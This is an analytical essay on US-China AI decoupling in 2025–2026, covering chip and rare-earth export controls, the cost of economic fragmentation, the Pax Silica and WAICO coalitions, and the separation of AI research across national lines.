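In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could not buy them. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a national cap on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the scheme to Allied rationing in the First World War. A company in the middle tier could avoid the cap by meeting American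 security conditions, one of which was to reassess its business with embargoed countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the tiers. At the same time, it warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export law, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. Third countries thus gained easier access to American chips and a reason to avoid the Chinese substitute.

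By then the two countries were also in a tariff war. China answered Trump's tariffs in April 2025 by requiring licences to export seven of the 17 rare earths, metals used in magnets, missile guidance and advanced chips. On 30 September the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Nine days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls. Foreign companies outside China would need Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. China had adopted the American method of regulating goods that foreigners make abroad. Beijing would also have learned from the licence applications which companies depended on its minerals, another example of the panopticon effect.

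Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, but both sides stepped back after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), China suspended the October controls and the ban on mineral exports to the United States, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Straits Times judges that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war, which is the purpose of a counter-chokepoint. But neither government repealed its rules, and both kept the power to bring them back.

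### The chips that China stopped buying

American chip policy loosened during the same year. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and the government let sales resume that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator then banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. By November, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to almost nothing, from 95 percent a few years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

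In December 2025 Trump also approved sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, but shipments were still minimal by July 2026. American licence conditions may have slowed them, but the episode shows that lifting a control does not restore the trade it stopped. The United States had already cut off chips twice, so Chinese officials had reason to expect a third time, and a company that had rebuilt its software around Huawei's chips would have had to pay to switch back. Beijing may also have wanted to reserve the domestic market for Huawei, and the American controls had given it a good argument for doing so.

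Washington has also been removing Chinese goods from its own AI supplies. In July 2026 the US communications regulator banned imports of new Chinese robots and power inverters, the devices that convert current for electrical equipment. It said it wanted to protect American AI construction from security threats and bring important industries home. Nobody in Washington had described the ban as an attack on China, but Lee (2026) reports in *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* that Beijing accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and promised to "resolutely retaliate" if the ban stayed.

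### Rented computing power

A chip ban is easy to get around if a company can rent the same chips abroad. The American rules of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention selling such an entity computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel said much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

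A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or about 20 other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips, so a Chinese company can still rent enough for modest work but not for a leading model. The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres if the owners start using them for restricted customers. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

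The rule strengthens both powers that Farrell and Newman described. It cuts off Chinese companies and requires chip suppliers to find out who owns the customers of foreign data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must presume that it is serving restricted companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

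The rule's future is uncertain. Commerce had earlier advised companies that export law did not cover sales of computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a new law to regulate them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies signs of a split within the government in the department's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The timing also suggests that individuals influence policy. Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned from Nvidia in a scandal earlier in November, and on 23 November Trump helped him get his job back.

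Beijing called the rule a breach of what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). But a week later China extended its pause on the minerals ban by two months. It held back a strong reply, so retaliation is not automatic. This restraint may not last, because the pause ends soon after the wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington has announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on China.

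At the start of December 2026 the main rules stood as follows.

| Measure | Immediate cause | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, October 2022 and October 2023 | China's military and AI progress | In force, with some Nvidia chips approved for sale |
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | US chip rules | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, December 2024 | Wider US chip rules | Paused to 27 January 2027, except for US military users |
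| US country tiers, January 2025 | Chinese access to chips through third countries | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| US ban on the H20, April 2025 | China's AI progress | Reversed in summer 2025 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | US tariffs | In force; the truce covers only the October additions |
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Evasion of US blacklists | Paused to 10 January 2027 |
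| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | The trade conflict, including the Affiliates Rule | Paused to 10 January 2027 |
| US limits on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

The pauses cover only some of the restrictions. Exporters still need a licence to ship gallium and germanium to any country, and the ban on sales to the American military has stayed in force throughout. In an email to VOA, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser described the latest extension as a suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

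### How much the race framing explains

The American chip rules cannot have started China's drive for self-reliance, because China's chip fund of 2014 and its AI plan of 2017 came years earlier. Aaronson reverses the usual account, saying that AI nationalism took hold in the United States, and then among its allies, after China made AI a national priority in 2015.

US export controls probably made China's drive to produce its own chips far more effective. A subsidy can pay for a chip factory, but it can't easily make AI companies buy chips that are worse than Nvidia's, and for years most Chinese companies bought Nvidia's. After the October 2022 controls, they could no longer count on getting them, so Chinese chipmakers gained customers that public money alone had not won. No one can know how fast China would have moved without the controls.

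Ordinary economic shocks pushed in the same direction. Phenomenal World traces Biden's interest in supply chains to the shortages and shipping delays of the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress passed large subsidies for American chip factories in August 2022, two months before the first chip rules. According to the same account, rivalry with China made public investment easier to pass after Biden's social programme had failed in Congress. Some of the separation that looks like a security measure was therefore industrial policy justified on security grounds. Investment was also splitting along political lines well before governments worried much about AI. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) cites a study which found that political alignment roughly doubled in importance for foreign direct investment between 2016 and 2022.

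The case for the race framing is strongest for the chip rules themselves. In September 2022, three weeks before the first of them, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that being a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Cairo Review, which opposes the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development by controlling computing power. Researchers first proposed it to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it, but the journal says that advocates in Washington narrowed it in 2021 and 2022 to slowing down China.

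Of the nine measures in the table, four are American limits on AI chips, two are Chinese replies to such limits, and three belong mainly to the wider trade conflict. Race framing explains at most six of the nine, or two-thirds, if it caused all four chip limits and, through them, both replies. The share could be lower because the United States might have restricted military uses of chips without any talk of an AI race. Adding the earlier Chinese programmes and the pandemic-era subsidies would lower it further. The count is also rough, since it gives a minor licence rule the same weight as a chip ban. So race framing can probably explain much of the split in AI chips and computing power, but only a minority of the wider separation between the two economies.

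American officials have invoked the AI race both to withhold chips from China and to sell them. Their choice probably depended more on who had the president's attention and how strongly China could retaliate than on the race itself.

### What separation costs

The best-known estimates of the economic damage come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar et al., January 2023) puts the long-run cost of splitting up world trade at 0.2 to 7 percent of world output. The low figure assumes limited barriers and businesses that find new suppliers easily, and the high one assumes severe barriers and slow, expensive adjustment. Adding technological decoupling raises the loss to 8 to 12 percent of national output in the worst-hit countries, partly because less knowledge spreads across borders through trade in advanced goods. A later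 IMF study, in the April 2023 *World Economic Outlook*, covered only foreign direct investment and estimated that splitting it into blocs would reduce world output by about 2 percent in the long run.

The range is so wide because the estimates come from different models with different assumptions about how far states separate. None of these models includes AI as a major input to the economy, a gap that Toledo and Montes-Rojas try to fill. They model an economy advanced in AI and a lagging one, which trade in "AI capital" such as data centres and chips. The further apart the two are politically, the more it costs to invest across the border. The lagging economy therefore gets less AI capital, its companies find it harder to borrow, and they invest less and hire fewer people.

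The model measures losses as the share of lifetime consumption that households would give up to avoid living in a divided world. The average loss is between 0.42 and 1.02 percent at roughly the present level of tension, and between 2.03 and 5.20 percent at an extreme level. The low end of each range applies if AI mainly makes workers more productive, and the high end if it mainly replaces them. About 38 percent of the loss comes from AI capital, and the rest would occur without it.

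| Loss of lifetime consumption if AI replaces workers | Present tension | Extreme tension |
|---|---|---|
| AI-advanced economy | 0.21% | 1.86% |
| AI-lagging economy | 1.35% | 6.48% |

The arithmetic behind these results has a problem. Toledo and Montes-Rojas give the cost of investing abroad as κ = 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × G), where G measures political distance from 0 to 1. They report that κ is about 0.013 at the present distance of 0.3 and about 0.048 at 0.9, nearly four times as high, and they use this rise to help explain why losses grow so steeply. But their formula gives 0.0104 and 0.0107, a rise of only about 3 percent. Either the steepness has some other cause in the model or the calculation contains an error. It is plausible that lagging economies lose more, since they depend more on foreign capital, but the exact sizes of the losses deserve little confidence.

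In a three-bloc version of the model, an economy on fairly good terms with both sides gains 0.51 percent at the present level of tension, because trade and investment pass through it. The gain rises to 0.72 percent at an intermediate level of tension, then almost disappears as the separation nears completion. Toledo and Montes-Rojas used Mexico's political distances, but data centres in Malaysia made money in much the same way. If this pattern is right, middle countries have a financial reason to keep the two sides partly connected and to resist pressure to choose between them. Rhodium Group expects some of these countries to go further and build AI systems outside the rivalry between the two powers.

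### What the losses imply for catastrophic risk

A loss of a few percent of consumption would hurt many people, but it would be far from a global catastrophe. The models do not include catastrophes, so their estimates can't show whether separation makes one more likely.

The economic stakes of separating AI supplies are small beside the catastrophic ones. If separation permanently reduced world consumption by 1 percent but also lowered the chance of losing everything by one percentage point, the two effects would roughly cancel out. If it instead raised that chance by one point, the total expected loss would be about double what economists report. An increase or decrease in catastrophic risk too small to measure could therefore outweigh the whole economic estimate.

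Economic losses could also affect the risk indirectly. If chips and data centres cost more, AI may advance more slowly, which would give researchers more time to make it safe. But if the slowdown falls mainly on the side that is behind, it would barely delay the leader, and might make the lagging side more willing to steal technology or take risks to catch up. The Cairo Review, a critic of the controls, argues that they have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and will cut into their research budgets. But that research mostly speeds up AI, so cutting it would not obviously make AI more dangerous.

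The uneven losses matter more for whether the cycle continues. If high costs fell on everyone, governments would have an economic reason to stop. But in Toledo and Montes-Rojas's model, the AI-advanced economy loses only about 0.2 percent at the present level of tension, and it gains slightly if AI mainly helps workers. Its government will therefore feel little economic pressure to lift its controls. China's controls on mineral exports have put sharper pressure on Washington so far, but that pressure will weaken as the United States and its partners open their own mines and refineries.

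## Whether Pax Silica and WAICO are economic blocs

The United States and China imposed most of the limits on chips and minerals on their own or by pressing one or two allies. Since December 2025, both have also recruited many more partners, the United States through Pax Silica and China through WAICO. The two groups are not much alike, though journalists often describe them as rival AI blocs. Pax Silica's members have promised little in writing, but the United States controls chips they badly want. WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters, but so far China has little to give its members or take away from them.

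### What the members of Pax Silica have agreed to

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline kept by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part, and that Taiwan, the European Union and Canada sent guests. In its launch statement, which LatestLY quotes, the State Department promised to reduce dependencies that others could use for coercion, and added that the partnership was "not about isolating others".

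The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that some observers saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department has maintained that the coalition is more about AI than semiconductors.

Qatar and the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, and India followed. The EU, Germany and Greece joined in June, in a week when ten countries signed, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August ITIF counted 25 signatories. It also counted 35 countries that had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits governments to growth-friendly AI policy over strict regulation.

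ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported in June that Pax Silica still rested on declarations of principle, which do not amount to a treaty. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the coalition, explained that he had wanted something nimbler than the G7 or the G20.

Members' remarks give a better idea of what they hope to gain. When the UAE signed Pax Silica, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said he expected his country to get faster treatment from the American committee that screens foreign investment, and technology that many countries lack (The National, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026). His expectations are weaker evidence than a record of investments approved or chips delivered.

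In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central warning, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under the draft, countries that stayed with the American side would share investment opportunities reserved for members, and countries that also joined China's organisation would lose their place. No public report appears to confirm that the department sent the letter. The leak may have had some of the same effect as sending it, since every government on the list could read the coverage, but a leaked draft does not commit the department to expelling anyone.

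The coalition's most detailed text so far is the San Francisco Declaration, which ten participants signed on 15 November 2026. They were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the UAE and India. Tulsa Today, an American news site, printed the full text. The signatories undertake to protect two kinds of things. One is sensitive technology, including software and know-how, that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is the critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power and communications networks. They also propose five working groups, on:

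- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The text uses Washington's term "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that some participants mean only artificial intelligence by it. The text does not mention China, but Beijing's press read it as aimed at China, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused the ten of building an "exclusive small circle".

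Ten of the 25 in the coalition signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". The others may simply not have been invited, so the missing signatures do not necessarily mean the coalition is split. Their absence still matters for chips, because the ten did not include the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

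### What the members of WAICO have agreed to

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, more than four months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal cannot have been a response to the American coalition. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, WAICO's work would include harmonising technical standards, making AI products from different countries work together and supporting open-source software. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of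 New International AI Organization* summarises a draft, published by Kazakhstan's government, that limited cooperation to civilian purposes and so would exclude military AI.

WAICO's founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No G7 or EU country signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out. Eight more governments signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members.

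The same spokesman, quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), said that China had been the first country to approve the agreement and was still working to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it is unclear whether the agreement is in force for everyone. WAICO does not appear to have held a first summit by early December.

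WAICO offers its members help more than trade. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). WAICO also offers members a say, which many of these governments lack elsewhere. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The aims that China has published do not require members to buy Chinese technology or avoid American technology in return.

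### The five tests applied

The five tests of a bloc give different results for the two coalitions.

| Test | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive membership | Partly: Washington has drafted a demand for it | No |
| Better access for members | Partly: some help with investment, no general right to chips | Hardly: a few benefits, not clearly reserved for members |
| Common barriers to outsiders | Not yet: each member enforces its own rules | No |
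| Dependence on a leader | Yes, for AI chips | Weak |
| Separate technical standards | No | Not yet, though members plan to work on standards |

Kazakhstan is the clearest evidence that membership is not exclusive. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* records that its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. About three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica itself. Stanciuc links Kazakhstan's position to its critical minerals, which both sides want. If so, Washington could not enforce a rule against joining both without giving up some of the supplies it created Pax Silica to secure.

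Qatar may belong to both coalitions. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), relying on Kazakhstan's AI ministry, names Qatar among WAICO's founders, but Stanciuc reported in August that Kazakhstan was the only country in both. The ministry may have mistaken a guest at the ceremony for a signatory. If the ministry was right, the United States let a WAICO founder sign the San Francisco Declaration three months after officials drafted the letter against dual membership.

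Members of the American coalition can also keep other ties with China. The San Francisco text does not require Singapore or Australia to stop discussing AI with Beijing, and Singapore has long made AI agreements with both the United States and China. It would be awkward for Washington to demand that either country end such talks, since it agreed in September to hold its own with China.

Membership in Pax Silica does little for a country's access to chips, as Singapore's case shows. Singapore, a founding member, signed in San Francisco one day before the US Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing power. The rule put Singapore under the same blanket licence requirement as Indonesia and Brazil, two founders of WAICO. American officials evidently chose these countries because chips there might end up serving Chinese companies. The UAE's case also suggests that membership matters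 little. It had joined Pax Silica months before the United States relaxed its chip limits for the country, a change that followed the Emirates' support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

WAICO gives its members even less preferential access. Xi offered the training places to all developing countries, not only WAICO members. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so membership cannot make those models easier to get. China's licence rules for gallium and germanium also make no exception for members.

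The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration support cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what to restrict. Some members do share controls, notably Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking machines, but Washington negotiated those limits with each country before Pax Silica existed. China has given WAICO no common barriers to enforce, and at the organisation's launch Xi criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI.

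The EU would be the hardest member to persuade to adopt common barriers. Germany and Greece cannot set their own tariffs on Chinese goods, so Pax Silica would need the agreement of EU institutions. Those institutions also want "digital sovereignty", which *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) counts among the main aims of European AI policy. A European government that wants control over its own technology has reason to join others in depending less on China, but much less reason to accept rules that would make it depend more on the United States. The San Francisco text does not resolve this conflict, because the "diversified and trusted" supply chains it calls for could mean more European suppliers or more American ones.

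Pax Silica passes the test of dependence on a leader, because its members could not replace American-designed AI chips for years. American chip designers also depend on Dutch machines and Asian factories, which gives a few members some power to refuse American demands. WAICO's members depend on China much less, because Huawei makes too few AI chips to equip them and China cannot take back a model they have already downloaded.

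Neither group has its own technical standards yet. WAICO is more likely to split the market because its members have made standards part of their work. If they adopted standards that American products could not meet, companies might have to build separate versions. But their stated goal is to make different countries' products work together, which would make a split less likely. Pax Silica's members do not even share an approach to regulation. The EU has a detailed AI law, while the American-led AI Opportunity Statement favours lighter rules.

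Only the first three tests define a bloc. Pax Silica partly meets two of them, and WAICO meets none. In December 2026, Pax Silica is an unfinished bloc that depends on American chips to hold it together, while WAICO is closer to a standards club with a training programme. Pax Silica could quickly become a full bloc if its working groups agreed on one list of technologies to withhold from the same outsiders and its members enforced it.

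### Why hardware splits more easily than software

Even a fully formed bloc might divide only part of AI. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) argues that governments can separate hardware, but that software crosses borders too easily to be fully separated. Customs officers can count and stop shipments of chips, but published model weights are files that people can copy across any border.

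Abilities can also spread from models whose weights are secret, through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's complaint about Chinese companies suggests that a developer can sometimes detect distillation, but only after millions of exchanges.

Demand makes software even harder to restrict. Stanciuc reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models have steadily taken business from closed American systems. It is hard to establish how many American companies rely on these models, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without telling anyone, and download counts include people who were only experimenting. The lack of reliable figures is a reason to take García-Herrero's argument seriously, because a government that cannot tell who uses a model would struggle to enforce a ban on it.

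But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Chinese companies got around hardware restrictions for years by renting chips in Southeast Asia. Access to frontier software is also partly restricted, because leading companies keep their weights secret and can refuse customers. Tran cites research in which open models trailed closed ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks. At that pace, anyone with enough chips would gain a closed model's new abilities within about a year. The gap may have changed since, and benchmarks can miss differences that matter in use.

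Restrictions on hardware also limit what people can do with software. Downloading a large model costs little, but serving it to millions of users takes many chips. If Chinese developers design future models mainly for Huawei's chips, those models may run less well on Nvidia's, and the split in hardware could gradually spread to software. The Chinese companies that publish their models' weights could also stop doing so, either for profit or because Beijing told them to.

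The most likely result is a deep split in the training of the most advanced models, with much less division in everyday use. An American-led bloc could therefore delay the spread of an ability that poses a catastrophic risk, but probably could not contain it. If anyone can download a model with that ability, coalition membership will not affect who has it.

### Middle powers and the number of developers

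Many members of both coalitions are trying to avoid a world of two AI blocs in which two sets of developers supply everyone else. The UAE has invested in large data centres and computing power under national control, and has its own Falcon models, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, called for "Collaborative Sovereignty" when his country signed in San Francisco. Under this approach, members protect their own capabilities together while relying less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

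Russia is trying something similar on the Chinese side. News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* reports that Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian software group InfoWatch, complained that a new law to support AI focused on large general-purpose models. She thought the law would not help Russia catch up with the United States and China, and would have preferred support for practical applications.

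These programmes could greatly increase the number of countries that develop AI without adding many at the frontier. A team can adapt an open-weight model with a modest supply of chips, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. Outside China, almost any government that wants that many chips must buy American designs, so Washington can largely decide which national programmes get close to the frontier. The UAE's data centres give it more computing power than most states have, but they do not make it independent of the United States.

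A bloc can increase or reduce the number of developers, depending on how its leader treats the members. If members trust Washington to keep supplying chips and models, many will buy American systems and drop expensive projects of their own. But they have a reason to keep those projects going if they fear Washington will cut them off, as the draft letter implied it might. A bloc held together by threats may therefore end up with more independent developers than one held together by reliable supplies.

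More developers would make any later agreement on AI harder to reach. Eight developers have 28 pairwise relationships, compared with one between two developers. But most of the additional developers would be months or years behind the leaders, and would matter for catastrophic risk only if models that far behind were already dangerous.

Some middle powers may have more influence as go-betweens than as AI developers. Tran calls them "technological swing states", countries with enough technical skill to matter and enough freedom to deal with both the United States and China. Tran's main examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran argues that because even developers cannot fully explain their models' behaviour, governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which gives some power to whoever runs these. The United States and China also have trouble verifying each other's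 AI capabilities and promises, and a country that both trust could do some of the checking.

Tran expects such states to use three strategies. They can delay choosing a side until they see which technology and rules prevail. They can side with one power on some matters, such as chips, and with its rival on others. Or they can translate between the two powers' rules, for example by running certification that both accept. Choosing a side too early is risky because a country that has built its data centres and laws around one supplier cannot easily switch.

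All three of Tran's countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it imposes no binding duties, so they may have sided with Washington only on supply-chain security while keeping their other options open. A request to stop selling a particular product to China would better test whether they have chosen a side, because they would lose American goodwill if they refused and their companies would lose sales if they agreed.

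Dividing the world into two blocs also leaves out most countries. Pax Silica's 25 signatories and WAICO's 38 come to 62 states if only Kazakhstan is in both. Adding every EU country that has not signed for itself brings the total to at most 83, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. The United States and China matter more than a count of states suggests, since they have nearly all the leading AI developers. Still, a more accurate picture is an American-led network with a committed core and a looser outer ring, an open organisation around China, and many countries that use technology from both.

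## What it means for AI research to become national

Governments can separate AI research itself, as well as the chips and minerals it depends on. Research becomes more national when a state uses citizenship or location to decide who may do it, who may use the results, or what it is for. States can go to four different lengths:

1. Screening: officials check foreign researchers, investors and joint projects, and stop some of them.
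2. Access limits: the state restricts who may use a finished model, receive its weights or see research results.
3. State direction: the government picks the goals and steers money, chips and staff toward them, while companies and universities still do the work.
4. A secret state project: the government gathers leading researchers and computing power into one programme and hides its work from everyone outside.

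A government can combine these measures or skip some of them. In late 2026 American and Chinese policy compared as follows.

| Degree | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022 | Travel curbs on AI researchers; an order to undo a foreign takeover |
| Access limits | An 18-day ban on foreigners using two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Draft export controls on leading models, October 2026 |
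| State direction | The Genesis Mission and military contracts | National plans to spread AI through industry |
| Secret state project | A proposal to Congress in 2024, but no public sign of a project | No public sign of a project |

### How far AI researchers have separated

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of research ties. It uses 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of research. For each year, it links two countries if researchers in both had written a paper together. A second network, built from citations, measures knowledge passing between countries.

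Raw counts can mislead, because countries that publish a lot collaborate a lot with almost everyone. In 2021 researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and only 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But the 52 papers were about 15 percent of Tunisia's international total, and the 198 were about 5 percent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real network with 500 randomised ones for each year. These kept each country's number of partners and total number of joint papers the same on average, but shuffled who worked with whom. They then gave each pair of countries a score,

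z = (w − E) / σ,

where w is the real number of joint papers, E is the average number in the randomised networks, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies between them.

A tie counted as significant if its average score for 2017 to 2021 was above 2. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries across four continents, while China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with old connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China had no significant tie with each other.

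The missing tie between the two countries is weaker evidence than it seems. When E is large, the formula behind the randomised networks makes σ nearly as large as E, so a pair of countries needs about three times the expected number of joint papers to score above 2. Two of the world's biggest producers could hardly reach that, since each is already expected to write a large share of its joint papers with the other. Britain, Germany, France and Italy also have no significant ties with each other, though nobody thinks they have stopped cooperating.

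Since the 2000s, the American and Chinese scores have fallen for both joint papers and citations. The raw numbers rose throughout, and since 2008 the two countries have written more AI papers together than any other pair. The scores fell because joint work grew more slowly than the growth of the two countries' research would predict.

This divergence began well before 2017, when fear of losing an AI race to China took hold in Washington, so the race framing cannot have started it. It more likely began because Chinese researchers found partners in many more countries as their universities improved. The race framing may have sped up the divergence later, but the study follows long-term trends and does not test whether they changed around 2017.

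Other countries' research ties do not follow the coalitions of 2026. Among the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, Britain and Germany moved toward the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved the other way, although India, Singapore and South Korea have since signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. Most of these results held when Gallo and colleagues randomised the networks in other ways. One exception was Australia, which then moved toward both powers instead of only toward China.

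The data on joint papers end in 2021, before the first American controls on AI chips and before ChatGPT. They also cover only published work, and the companies that build the leading models now leave many of their methods unpublished. Frontier research could therefore be much more divided by country than the data indicate.

### Screening researchers and deals

From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department investigated Chinese researchers working in the United States as part of the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage and intellectual property theft. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, also began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses data on more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with Chinese colleagues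 with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese colleagues became less productive relative to the others, and the drop was larger in the influence of their papers than in the number.

Most of these scientists worked in medicine and biology, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI, but it suggests that screening can discourage people nobody has accused of wrongdoing. A researcher who leaves the United States because of screening may well take a job in China.

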